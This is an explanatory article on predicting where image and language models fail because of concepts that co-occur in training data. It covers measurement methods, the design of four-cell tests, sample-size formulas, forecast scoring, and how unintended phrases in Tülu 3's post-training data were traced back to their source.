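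A developer can measure MDL before fine-tuning, which makes it useful for forecasting. Lovering and colleagues note that they did not show that extractability causes a model to use a feature. They also used sentences generated from templates, with one shortcut at a time.

Size is one thing that makes an image feature easy to extract. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) made pictures containing a circle and a square whose colours each indicated the right answer most of the time. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, relied too heavily on the larger shape's colour, even when it was the less reliable clue. In a typical photograph of a cow, the ground takes up more space than the cow, which could be part of why models learn backgrounds so readily.

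Extractability and co-occurrence are related, however. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured how available a shortcut was to a model during training, and found that availability rose with the shortcut's correlation with the right answer. When there were two shortcuts, its measure could not detect the one the model learned later. An auditor who finds one learned coupling shouldn't assume it is the only one.

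### How many counterexamples are enough

Whether the 1% of counterexamples in the cow and camel data is enough depends on how hard it is to tell a cow from a camel. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) show in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* that the answer can vary widely. They rewarded GPT-2 for continuing a film review positively if the prompt had a certain feature and negatively if it didn't. In one task the feature was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the shortcut was the word "review" next to the rating.

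GPT-2 ignored the shortcut without any counterexamples when the true feature was very easy to extract. For three progressively harder features, including the rating, it needed counterexamples in 1%, 5% and 50% of the training prompts.

In the hardest task, adding that many counterexamples sharply reduced GPT-2's reward on ordinary prompts that contained both the feature and the shortcut. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the true feature appeared too rarely and the model learned to write negative text whatever the prompt. A developer who adds counterexamples should also retest the common combinations.

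The pattern with reward-based learning was broadly the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. These results come from small versions of GPT-2, but they matter for chatbots because post-training often uses the same kind of learning.

### Model size and longer training

A larger model isn't necessarily less prone to shortcuts. In another experiment, Hermann and colleagues trained small networks on data with a true feature that gave the right answer 90% of the time and a shortcut that gave it 85% of the time but had a signal 64 times as strong. The networks relied on the shortcut more than an ideal classifier would, and adding layers increased this excess reliance. In Qu and Xie's tests of CLIP, the gap between common and rare pairs also barely shrank in the largest model.

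Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied how language models learn new facts and found that the wording of the training text mattered far more than size. They invented countries, their capitals and an animal each capital was famous for, then trained models on one of two kinds of text. One stated each fact plainly, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton." The other gave several cities a colour each and then stated the colour of the capital, so the right city appeared with the country no more often than the wrong ones.

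| | Plain statements | Indirect text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, direct questions | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B, two-step questions | 38.8% | 92.5% |
| Llama 3 70B, direct questions | 100% | 97.5% |
| Llama 3 70B, two-step questions | 35.0% | 91.2% |

Models mostly learn word associations from plain statements. These associations are enough to answer a direct question but not to reason through a two-step one, such as which animal the capital of Andoria is famous for. The larger model did no better, although the researchers trained it with a method that updates fewer parameters.

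They also found a simple way to tell the two kinds of learning apart. After training on plain statements, a model gave "Copperton" about the same probability whether the sentence began "The capital city of Andoria is" or "The capital city of Andoria is not". A forecaster can run this check on any model whose next-word probabilities are available.

Longer training may weaken the link between co-occurrence counts and behaviour. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on transcripts of conversations with children, which include notes about the scene. They gave each word one code in the notes and an unrelated code in speech, so a model had to learn that the two codes for "book" were connected. They then measured how much more probability the model assigned to the spoken word "book" when the notes mentioned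 a book than when they mentioned something else, such as a toy.

For 100 nouns, the researchers compared this gain with how often the two codes appeared in the same passage. In Transformers, these counts explained a growing share of the variation in the gain between nouns early in training, but a shrinking share later, even as the gain kept growing. The same happened, a little less clearly, when the researchers replaced the notes with images.

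This is a reason to be cautious about using counts to rank couplings in a fully trained model, but it doesn't show that training removes couplings. The gain reflects a link between each object and its name, and if a model had learned all 100 links well, its gain would also have little relation to the counts.

### Concepts that share directions

In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which combinations of concepts a particular language model will get wrong without testing it on them. Their method relies on how the model represents concepts. A model's activations at one layer can be treated as a vector in a high-dimensional space, and each feature corresponds to a direction in that space.

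A model has more features than dimensions, so their directions can't all be at right angles. This is called *superposition*. The model can read the strength of one feature without picking up any of another at right angles to it, but if the two are 60 degrees apart, a simple reading of the first also picks up half the strength of the second. In theory the model could still separate them perfectly if few features are active at once and there is no noise. Lu and colleagues argue that real models do this imperfectly, so concepts with similar directions get mixed up when a task needs both.

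They call their measure *compositional interference* (CI). For a set S of features with directions a₁, a₂ and so on, it is:

CI = maxᵢ (1/|S|) Σⱼ≠ᵢ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|

The cosine is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical ones. For each feature, the formula adds up its overlap with all the others and divides by the number of features. CI is the highest of these results. Here is an example with three directions in a plane:

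| Feature | Direction | Overlap with the other two | Sum divided by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.6 + 0 | 0.20 |
| B | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 + 0.8 | 0.47 |
| C | (0, 1) | 0 + 0.8 | 0.27 |

The three features have a CI of 0.47 because B overlaps with both A and C. For two features, CI is half the absolute cosine between them, so A and B alone would have a CI of 0.3, and A and C alone would have a CI of 0.

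Co-occurrence may partly determine which concepts have similar directions in a model. Lu and colleagues cite earlier work in which features that often appear together have directions at right angles. A model seldom has to distinguish features that rarely appear together, so overlap between their directions would do little harm. This could explain why rare combinations cause errors, but nobody seems to have tested the whole chain from co-occurrence counts to directions to errors in a large model.

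### How well interference predicted failures

The first test used SCAN, an artificial task in which a model turns commands such as "jump twice" into a list of actions. Lu and colleagues trained small Transformers of several widths on between 4% and 80% of the distinct commands. To estimate the direction for a word like "jump", they averaged each model's activity over many commands containing it. They then ranked unseen commands by CI. Commands with higher CI were generally more likely to fail. This mostly held among commands with the same number of concepts, though the effect was weaker for the shortest commands.

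The second test used two-step questions, such as "In what year was the writer of *1984* born?" It included only questions whose steps the model could answer separately, so a wrong answer meant the model had failed to combine them. The third test used facts in ten languages. It compared the direction of a fact in English with a set of directions typical of text in another language, such as Dutch, so the question did not need to be translated.

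Each ranking's score is the area under its precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of real failures among the flagged items, averaged over all cut-offs. A random ranking's score would equal the overall failure rate.

| Task | Model | Failure rate | Score of the CI ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, 4% of commands | Transformer of width 12 | 30% | 46% |
| Two-step questions | Llama 3.2 3B | 78% | 87% |
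| Two-step questions | OLMo 7B | 79% | 84% |
| Two-step questions | Qwen2.5 14B | 60% | 70% |
| Facts in Dutch | Llama 3.2 3B | 22% | 42% |
| Facts in Korean | Llama 3.2 3B | 71% | 77% |
| Facts in Chinese | Qwen2.5 14B | 24% | 23% |

The ranking beat chance for all ten languages with Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 2 7B, and for all but Chinese with Qwen2.5 14B. Qwen trained on a lot of Chinese text, so it may recall facts directly in Chinese instead of combining an English fact with the Chinese language.

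These scores can help a developer choose what to test first, but they are too weak to predict individual answers. On Llama's two-step questions, CI correlated at −0.21 with whether the answer was correct, which explains about 4% of the variation. After the researchers grouped questions with similar CI, the correlation was between −0.85 and −0.89, because averaging removes much of the variation between individual results, as it did for CLIP. OLMo and Qwen also did slightly better on the questions with the highest CI than on those just below them, so the highest-ranked questions aren't always the hardest.

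Predictions for whole topics were less consistent. On facts held back for testing, a topic's interference had a significant negative correlation with Llama's accuracy in five of the ten languages, and in Vietnamese the correlation was slightly positive.

### Interference compared with co-occurrence counts

Lu and colleagues had the full training data for SCAN, so they could compare CI with two simple counts. One was the average frequency of the concepts in a command, and the other was how often pairs of them occurred together, averaged over all pairs. Both had only weak correlations with whether the model got the command right, as did CI in several settings:

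| | Weakest correlation | Strongest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | −0.003 | −0.13 |
| Co-occurrence | −0.02 | −0.14 |
| CI | −0.04 | −0.28 |

CI had the strongest correlation in 11 of the 13 settings with enough errors to analyse. This is evidence that a model's internals can reveal more than simple counts, but it is weak evidence against co-occurrence in general. Unlike PMI, an average of raw co-occurrence doesn't adjust for how common each concept is. The negative signs mean that commands made of *more* common pairs failed slightly more often, which suggests that this adjustment matters. The pattern may arise because connecting words like "and" are very common in SCAN and appear in its longer commands. SCAN is also artificial, and nobody has compared CI with PMI on natural text.

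A second experiment tested whether CI reveals anything that the training data doesn't determine. The researchers trained models on exactly the same SCAN data, changing only the random seed, and kept 75 that made enough errors to analyze. They tried to predict each model's failures with its own CI ranking and with the rankings from the other 74. On average, a model's own ranking predicted its failures better than 41 of the other 74 did, compared with 37 expected by chance.

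The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.008), so models trained on identical data differ in ways that CI detects. But a ranking from another model was nearly as good, which suggests that most of what CI measured on this task came from the data or the commands.

CI also has several practical limits:

- It requires access to the model's internal activity, which outsiders don't have for the leading commercial models.
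- It still requires some test results. The researchers used 10% of the combined examples to choose which layer to measure.
- The calculation is delicate. They first had to subtract the average activity for each broad type of prompt. Without this step, the correlation for two-step questions changed from −0.21 to +0.18.
- It doesn't predict which wrong answer the model will give. For that, a forecaster would still need something like conditional probability.

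The largest model they tested has 14 billion parameters, and they leave reasoning models to future work.

### Reading couplings from the weights

CI estimates which concepts a model will struggle to combine. An older approach, the *attribution map*, is used to find out which concepts push a model towards a particular answer. It highlights the parts of an input that most affect the output. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested such maps on models they had trained to rely on artificial signals. The maps were ineffective when the user didn't already know what to look for, especially for signals with no clear location, such as a blurred background. Some also highlighted a signal that the model didn't use.

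Păduraru, Bărbălau and colleagues (2024), in *WASP*, look at a classifier's weights instead. The method uses the fact that CLIP represents pictures and words in the same space:

1. Add a final layer to CLIP with one list of weights per class, and set each list to CLIP's representation of the class name, such as "fire truck".
2. Train this layer on the labelled pictures. The weights drift away from the class name towards whatever else helps to identify the class.
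3. Collect concepts from automatic captions of the pictures, and use a language model to remove any that describe a class.
4. Score each remaining concept by its similarity to the class's weights, minus its lowest similarity to any class. If "forest" has a similarity of 0.3 to landbirds and 0.1 to waterbirds, it scores 0.2 for landbirds.
5. Keep the concepts that score highest, with a cut-off that adapts to each class.

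On ImageNet, this method linked firefighters to the class "fire truck". The trained model then labelled a picture of firefighters and a peafowl "fire truck", although the picture contained no truck and "peafowl" is itself an ImageNet class. Because the method uses the model's weights, it doesn't need pictures that already expose the mistake. It can also skip couplings in the data that the model didn't learn.

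To check the concepts, Păduraru and colleagues added them to the text prompts that CLIP uses for classification without extra training. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 35% to 50%. On CivilComments, where they used a text model instead of CLIP, accuracy on the worst group rose from 33% to 53%, while average accuracy fell from 80% to 71%. The gains on the worst groups suggest the concepts are relevant, but they don't measure how often the trained classifier will fail because of them. WASP misses anything the captions leave out.

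Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, train a *cross-layer transcoder* on an image model. This relative of the SAE uses interpretable features to imitate part of the computation in every layer. Its fixed weights show how strongly each feature feeds into later ones. These connections form a *concept circuit*, a graph of which concepts influence which others.

Raw weights can be large between features that are rarely active together, so Chen and colleagues multiply each weight by how often both features are active. They tested this score by switching off the ten concepts it ranked highest for each of 50 ImageNet classes, which reduced CLIP's accuracy from 60% to 22%. Accuracy fell only to 48% when they chose the ten concepts by weight alone, and to 50% when they chose them by co-occurrence alone. The combined score identified what the model relied on much better than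 either measure did separately.

To find spurious correlations, they look for concepts that weigh heavily in the circuit but rarely occur with the class in pictures pooled from three datasets. In a model trained on ImageNet, this flagged graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds, both of which earlier work had also found. A forecaster could use a sample of deployment pictures instead of the pooled ones, and predict that the model will label a picture of an empty feeder as a hummingbird.

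The same rule would probably miss the coupling between cows and grass, because grass is common in pictures of cows from almost any source and the method classifies concepts that are both heavily weighted and common as "causal". Chen and colleagues also show results for only two classes, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

There is stronger evidence that the circuits can locate a known background coupling. Switching off the features tied to only one kind of background in Waterbirds raised CLIP's accuracy on waterbirds over land from 48% to 71%, and lowered its accuracy on landbirds over land by three percentage points. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen active features lowered accuracy on those waterbirds to 22%. However, the circuits capture the model's attention mechanism only indirectly, and a person still has to interpret the features.

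### Checking with examples already in the data

A developer can also check for a learned coupling without examining the model's internals. Before writing any new test inputs, Ravuru and Srivastava look at training examples that contain a cue but have a label that contradicts it. If a model has linked mentions of a religion with toxicity, it should mislabel harmless comments as toxic more often when they mention the religion. Ravuru and Srivastava test whether the difference in rates is statistically significant and drop any cue for which it isn't.

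This takes only a pass over existing data, but it can understate the problem, because a model may have memorised the exceptions it saw in training. Held-out examples would avoid that. The check is also impossible for the most extreme couplings. If every cow in the data stands on grass, there is no image of a cow on sand to test, so someone has to find or make one.

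## Building tests that separate coupled concepts, and scoring the forecast

Suppose a developer finds 100 photographs of cows on sand, and a model gets 40 of them wrong. The missing grass might be the reason, but the cows might also be small and far away, or the model might be poor at recognising cows anywhere. To find out, the developer needs comparison photographs that vary the cow and the grass separately and keep everything else as similar as possible.

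### Four groups of inputs

The smallest complete test of a coupling has four groups of inputs, or *cells*: both concepts together, each concept alone, and neither. For the cow and camel classifier, the cells are cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. If the model relies on the ground, it will make errors on cows on sand and camels on grass. If glare makes beach photographs hard to classify, the model will make errors on both animals when they stand on sand.

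The same design works for a model that answers questions. Here are made-up results for the question "Is there a chair in this picture?", with the share of "yes" answers in each cell:

| | Chair in the picture | No chair |
|---|---|---|
| Table in the picture | 95% | 30% |
| No table | 85% | 5% |

The right-hand column measures filling-in. Among pictures with no chair, the model reports one in 30% of those with a table and 5% of those without, so the table adds 25 percentage points. The left-hand column measures recognition. The model misses 15% of the chairs in pictures without a table and 5% of the chairs in pictures with one.

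A tester who used only pictures of tables without chairs would see the 30% but could not tell how much of it was due to the table. The early version of LLaVA answered "yes" to nearly everything, so it would score badly on those pictures whether or not it had linked tables with chairs. Using only pictures that contain chairs leaves the same ambiguity as Qu and Xie's yes/no questions.

### Controls that are equally common

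A model might also say "chair" because chairs are common everywhere. To rule this out, the tester can ask about a second object that is as common as a chair but has no special link with tables. Suppose a million training photographs have these counts:

| | Chair | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs with the object | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Photographs with a table | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Expected together by chance | 2,000 | 2,000 |
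| Actually together | 20,000 | 2,000 |

The tester shows the model pictures of tables with neither a chair nor a dog and asks about both. If the model reports a chair in 30% of the pictures and a dog in 12%, the frequency of the objects can't explain the 18-point difference. POPE's comparison of common objects with objects that often appear alongside those in the picture is a rough version of this test.

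For recognition errors, the control is a pair of concepts that are each as common as the flagged ones but occur together about as often as expected by chance. Accuracy rises with the logarithm of frequency, so a 20% difference in frequency should hardly matter, but a tenfold difference could by itself produce a gap in accuracy. It also helps to check that the model recognises both control objects in ordinary pictures, since equally common objects can differ a lot in how easy they are to see.

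### Collecting, pasting, generating and rewriting

*Natural photographs* are the most realistic inputs, and the *FOCUS* collection shows that people can find them for many objects in unusual places. Photographs of this kind are slow to collect, though, and usually differ from ordinary ones in more than the background. For example, people may photograph a cow on a beach from further away. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) describes a similar problem in tests for gender bias, where uncontrolled colours and backgrounds distort the results. Taking all four cells from the same source and matching them on the animal's size removes some of these differences.

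*Pasting* an object onto a new background removes more of them. The Waterbirds dataset, built in 2019 and still used to test models, has birds pasted onto the wrong backgrounds. But a pasted bird has odd edges, no shadow and sometimes the wrong size, and a model may fail because of those flaws. To avoid this, testers can paste in every cell, as Qu and Xie did in their test of CLIP. A cow cut out of one meadow and pasted onto another looks about as artificial as a cow pasted onto a beach, so comparing the two cancels most of the effect.

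Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) built a medical version in *Seeing What Is Actually There*. They took brain scans of the same patient made with different MRI settings and replaced the tumour in one scan with the same region from another. The scans line up exactly, so only the contrast is out of place. A model that examines the image closely should detect that the tumour doesn't match the tissue around it.

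*Generated images* are quick to make in large numbers, but the generator may have learned the coupling that the test is supposed to break. 央视新闻's *AI画不对13个鸡蛋？* (2026), a report by China's state broadcaster on why AI struggles to draw 13 eggs, describes image generators that draw 12, 15 or 16 instead. Egg boxes usually hold 12, 16 or 30, so most training pictures probably show those numbers. Thirteen eggs may also be hard to draw because 13 is prime, so they can't fill a neat rectangle, as Wang Jinqiao of the Chinese Academy of Sciences points out in the report.

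The report advises users to ask for eggs scattered on a table, or to generate 12 and then add one. A tester who wants to separate "egg box" from "twelve" can use only the second method, because scattering the eggs removes the box.

Unless someone checks the pictures, the generator's mistakes get counted as failures of the model being tested. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) asked an image generator for Audi cars with five circles in the logo and often got the usual four. A model that correctly counted four would then be marked wrong, so they reviewed every picture by hand. But the combinations that a generator can't draw may well be the most strongly coupled ones, and discarding the bad pictures removes them from the test. Vo and colleagues began with 100 animals and ended with usable pictures of 91.

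*Rewriting* is the equivalent for text. To test whether a model links a religion with toxicity, a tester can take harmless comments and swap the religion for something neutral. To test whether the form of a question like "Is 5+8=13?" triggers a rebuttal, the tester can ask for the same check in other words. A language model can do the rewriting, but it tends to change other things, such as length, politeness and spelling. As with pasting, the tester can control for this by rewriting the text in every cell, including those that keep the concept, and having someone who doesn't know the test's purpose confirm that the meaning is the same.

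Rewriting the question can also help locate a coupling in an image model. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) asked models to count the body parts of unusual animals, then replaced names in the questions, like "parrot", with "animal". The answers hardly changed, so the picture of the parrot must have been enough to trigger the usual number.

### Extra legs and missing wheels

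Vo and colleagues built their test from familiar things with one detail changed, such as a dog with five legs or an Adidas logo with four stripes. They asked neutral questions like "How many legs does this animal have?" The five models, which were among the best of early 2025 and included Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unaltered originals correctly. On the altered images they averaged 17%:

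| What the models had to judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Legs on animals with one leg too many | 2% |
| Parts of car and shoe logos | 6% |
| Stars and stripes on flags | 9% |
| Pieces on a chessboard | 26% |
| Rows and columns of a game board | 2% |
| Optical illusions | 51% |
| One odd cell in a patterned grid | 22% |

The average overstates how well the models did, because it includes the questions about illusions. Those questions had only two possible answers, and half of them were about unaltered illusions, so random guessing would also score about 51%. The other six tasks average 11%. About three quarters of all answers would have been right for the ordinary object, which is good evidence that the models recalled the number instead of counting.

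People with limited time scored between about 45% and 96% on this test, so its failure rates probably reflect ordinary difficulty as well as coupling. In another experiment, Vo and colleagues removed the background from the images. Accuracy rose by 21 points, and the share of usual answers fell by 41 points. Other mistakes replaced about half of the usual answers that disappeared, so breaking the association didn't always make the models count correctly.

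Newer models vary enormously on this test. ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) and the company's page for its next model, ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0*, give scores for it alongside scores for CountBench, a test of counting in ordinary pictures:

| Model | Altered objects | Ordinary counting |
|---|---|---|
| Seed2.0 Pro | 77 | 96 |
| Seed1.8 | 62 | 96 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 51 | 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 | 91 |
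| GPT-5.2 | 28 | 91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 91 |
| GPT-5.1 | 22 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21 | 90 |

Seed2.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 score 5 points apart when counting parts of ordinary objects and 56 points apart on altered ones, so a developer who looked only at the ordinary test would have no warning of the larger gap. These scores aren't quite comparable with the original 17%, since Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 24% here but scored 16% in Vo and colleagues' evaluation. The test has also been public since May 2025, so some of the improvement could come from training on similar pictures. There seem to be no published scores for the leading models of late 2026.

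*CounterCount* is a cleaner test and covers some newer models. It consists of 554 pairs of pictures that differ in a single edit, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. People were right on 98.9% of the ordinary pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones, so the edits barely made the task harder for them. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. In 77% of their errors on altered pictures, the models gave the usual number.

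The lack of reasoning before answering seems to explain little of the result. When Alzahrani and colleagues turned reasoning on for four open models, accuracy rose by only 3.8 points. The models may also have treated the odd pictures as mistakes and given the answer the user probably expected, but telling all 16 models that some images had been altered, and to count only what they saw, raised accuracy by only 4.3 points.

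Counting difficulty is still a confounder here. Accuracy on altered pictures was 69% when the right answer was two, but 20% when it was seven or more, and we can't tell from the two cells in this design how much of that drop comes from coupling. It would help to add a third set of pictures that show the same quantities, but of things with no usual number, such as biscuits on a plate.

Models gave the usual number for 64–67% of the pictures with a part removed, but only 22–36% of those with a part added. This difference matters because missing parts are much more common in real life than extra ones. A vet's chatbot may be sent a photograph of a three-legged dog, and a camera on an assembly line may have to spot a missing bolt.

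None of these studies counted anything in training data. Dogs and four legs probably go together in any large collection of pictures, but the results can't show whether a stronger coupling causes more errors. Vo and colleagues ordered their tasks by the popularity of the subject, from animals down to grids they had invented. Accuracy doesn't follow that order closely, as the game boards show, and the tasks differ in too many other ways for the comparison to mean much. Testing a forecast requires choosing the concept pairs from the counts.

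### How many inputs are needed

Qu and Xie's gap for CLIP was 14 points, so a forecaster might want to be able to detect a fall in accuracy from 70% to 56%. The usual formula for the number of inputs in each cell is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% *power*, which means that it will detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. The result is

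n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.2464) / 0.0196 ≈ 183

Smaller effects need far more inputs, with about 1,370 per cell to tell 70% from 65%. Detecting a difference between two gaps, such as the gap for a flagged pair and the gap for its control, takes about twice as many inputs per cell as detecting a single gap of the same size, because the result depends on four uncertain rates instead of two.

Using edited pairs can greatly reduce the number of pictures a test needs. Suppose a model gets both versions of a picture right 53% of the time, only the original right 17% of the time, and only the altered version right 3% of the time. Its accuracies are again 70% and 56%. Only the pairs with different outcomes show whether the edit changed accuracy, and a test that compares just those needs about 78 pairs in total, or 156 pictures, instead of the 366 needed without pairing.

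These figures assume that the inputs are independent, which they often aren't. Vo and colleagues' animal test has 273 images, but they show 91 animals at three sizes each, and size made little difference to the results, so the test is statistically closer to 91 images. Similarly, 183 photographs of one herd on one beach amount to fewer than 183 independent inputs. For a claim about rare combinations in general, one picture of each of 183 combinations is much better evidence than 183 pictures of one combination.

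### Scoring the forecast

Before running the test, the forecaster should write down the flagged pairs, the controls, the expected failure rates and the rules for marking answers. Otherwise it is too easy to find a coupling afterwards that seems to explain whatever went wrong.

Scoring should separate the usual wrong answer from other wrong answers, because only the usual one is evidence of the coupling. Alzahrani et al. and Sun et al. both classify answers as correct, usual or other.

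Suppose the model fails on 60 of 200 flagged inputs and 20 of 200 controls. Its failure rate is 30% on the flagged inputs and 10% on the controls, a difference of 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12 to 28.

Sun and colleagues' results show why the excess matters more than the raw rate. GPT-5's accuracy fell 32 points, from 78.3% on the original images to 46.7% on the altered ones, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell 24 points, from 70.7% to 46.6%. Their scores on the altered images alone would make the two models look equally vulnerable. Both drops may be larger than a user would see, because the prompts stated the usual fact before the question.

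**Ranking.** A forecast can also give each input its own probability of failure. Here is a small example:

| Input | Forecast chance of failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on a beach | 80% | Failed |
| Camel in a meadow | 60% | Correct |
| Cow in snow | 40% | Failed |
| Camel on a road | 20% | Correct |
| Cow in a meadow | 10% | Correct |

*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen success. Two failures and three successes make six pairs. The cow on a beach ranks above all three successes, and the cow in snow ranks above two of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random forecasts get 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gets 1, regardless of the overall failure rate.

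**Calibration.** Forecasts are *calibrated* if about 20% of the inputs with a forecast of 20% fail, and so on for every other value. AUROC doesn't measure this, because it depends only on the order. The *Brier score* does. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, where a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0, so lower is better:

(0.2² + 0.6² + 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1²) / 5 = 0.16

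Giving every input a 40% chance of failure, which is the overall failure rate, would produce a Brier score of 0.24. Halving every probability in the table would leave the AUROC at 0.83 but raise the Brier score to 0.22.

AUROC and the Brier score can both make a useful forecast look nearly worthless. CLIP's estimated error rate is 67% for pictures with the lowest PMI and 53% for those with the highest. On an equal mix of the two groups, a forecaster who predicted these rates exactly would be perfectly calibrated but would have an AUROC of only about 0.57. The Brier score would be 0.235, only slightly better than the 0.240 from giving every picture a 60% chance of failure. It therefore makes sense to score the predicted failure rate of each combination as well as the predictions for single inputs.

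### Which failures to fix first

A large effect on a rare input may matter less than a small effect on a common one. The number of extra failures that a coupling will cause is:

expected excess failures = number of requests × share with the combination × excess error rate

A combination in 0.5% of traffic that adds 20 points of error causes 1,000,000 × 0.005 × 0.20 = 1,000 extra failures per million requests. Here it is with two others:

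| Share of traffic | Excess error | Extra failures per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 points | 1,500 |
| 0.5% | 20 points | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 60 points | 60 |

The most dramatic failure comes last, and the first is so small that a test with 183 inputs per cell would probably miss it. The formula uses the excess over the controls because fixing the coupling wouldn't prevent the other failures.

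These numbers are less certain than they look, because the confidence interval of 12 to 28 points gives a range of 600 to 1,400 around the 1,000, and the share of traffic is often a guess before launch. Some failures are also much worse than others. Sixty missed tumours would matter more than 1,500 mislabelled cows, so a developer may want to multiply each row by a severity weight.

### Methods that start from the errors

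*Error-slice discovery* works in the opposite direction. It takes the mistakes that a model has already made and looks for groups of them that have something in common. Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, did this in four steps:

1. Run the model on held-out examples (a *validation set*) and record which ones it gets wrong.
2. Convert each picture into CLIP's list of numbers.
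3. For each class, train a simple classifier to separate the model's errors from its correct answers using those numbers.
4. Find the captions that CLIP places furthest on the side of the errors. These describe the failure in words.

They tried it on a model that classified faces as old or young, trained on data in which most old faces were men's and most young faces were women's. Old women and young men made up 33% of the images but 89% of those the method flagged as likely errors. Nobody had to specify that gender was the problem, which is an advantage over counting labelled concepts.

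However, the method needs errors to analyse. The validation set for the faces had equal numbers of each age and gender, so it contained plenty of old women. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, Jain and colleagues' model was 93% accurate and made too few mistakes to analyse, so they switched to a weaker model trained on a fifth of the data. No method could find a pattern in the about two mismatches in a held-out set of 200 cow and camel photographs.

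Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, address another weakness: a description from CLIP may not give the reason for the model's mistake. They use a model that first predicts concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then bases its diagnosis only on those. They can therefore change one concept at a time to see which ones cause the errors, then group the errors by the concepts the model got wrong. The method works only for models built this way, which excludes most image and language models in use.

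CB-SLICE also ranks the groups it finds so that a person can look at the most informative ones first. A group ranks higher if its members get the same wrong label and resemble each other, and lower if it is very small. Penalizing very small groups is sensible because a handful of errors is often noise. But the penalty would also tend to push rare combinations down the list, since they too produce only a handful of errors in an ordinary validation set.

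The two approaches complement each other. Counting can flag a combination that is missing from the validation set, and the four cells supply examples of it. If the model then fails on inputs forecast to be safe, grouping those errors may reveal a concept that nobody thought to label.

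## Finding unintended couplings in a language model's post-training data

Tülu 3 is one of the few models for which researchers have both searched the training data for couplings and traced failures back to that data. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, made Tülu 3 by post-training Meta's Llama 3.1, and published all the data it used to do so. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate about 940,000 example responses.

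Post-training examples come from many smaller datasets, each meant to teach one thing, such as solving maths problems, writing code or correcting a user's false assumptions. Prompts in the same dataset usually share a style as well as a purpose. A model can therefore learn to associate the style with the behaviour the dataset teaches, and apply that behaviour to a prompt that has the same style but a different purpose. Murray and colleagues call this "chunky post-training", because the data comes in chunks and the model learns the accidental differences between them.

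### From the data to the model

Jiang and colleagues started by labelling 10,000 of the fine-tuning examples with SAE features. They then looked for prompt features that had a high NPMI with response features. Maths, lists and LaTeX (a notation for typesetting formulas) in the prompt were associated with "hope" in the response, because the data included maths problems whose solutions contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". A language model that searched the same data for correlations missed this one.

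Murray and colleagues found the pattern in over 100,000 examples. When a problem has parts numbered "1." and "2.", the solution includes the phrase 93% of the time. If the phrase rarely occurs elsewhere, it appears in about 11% of all examples, so it is nearly nine times as common in two-part problems as in the data overall. The PMI is then only about 3.1, but the NPMI is about 0.97 because the two concepts almost always appear together.

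The phrase came from a formatting instruction given to the model that wrote the solutions. It is harmless and unrelated to the task, which makes it easy to study.

The coupling in the data did not show which feature of a prompt would trigger the phrase, because the same problems tended to have several unusual features at once. Jiang and colleagues listed five candidate features and had a language model write new problems that varied them separately. A problem could have several numbered parts, a single part, or a single part with its information in a list. It could have a named character, an unnamed character or no character, and it could be about maths or coding.

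Tülu 3 had learned to use the phrase when a problem had several parts and a character. It also used the phrase when answering some coding questions with this combination, and used it less often for problems with a single part and no character. Meta's own assistant version of Llama 3.1 never used the phrase.

To confirm the cause, Murray and colleagues retrained the model with different numbers of these examples, some with the phrase and some with it deleted. Models fine-tuned without the phrase never produced it. In the other models, how often the phrase appeared depended on the number of examples of each kind.

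The data pointed to the kind of prompt that would make the phrase more likely and to the phrase's exact words, but nobody predicted how often it would appear.

### Searching for failures with SURF

A search of the data can return many harmless couplings like this one. Murray and colleagues start from harmful behaviour instead. Their first tool, SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures), uses only a model's responses to prompts, so it also works on commercial models.

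A person first writes a rubric that describes a type of failure, such as contradicting a user who is right. SURF also needs a pool of prompt attributes, which are short descriptions like "The query is in Russian". The researchers took theirs from Tülu 3's fine-tuning prompts. The search then runs as follows:

1. Draw up to five attributes at random and have a language model write a prompt that fits all of them. Do this about 360 times.
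2. Send the prompts to the model being tested.
3. Have another language model score each response against the rubric from 0 to 100. A score above 70 means a clear failure.
4. Pool the results with those from earlier rounds and keep only the highest-scoring ones.
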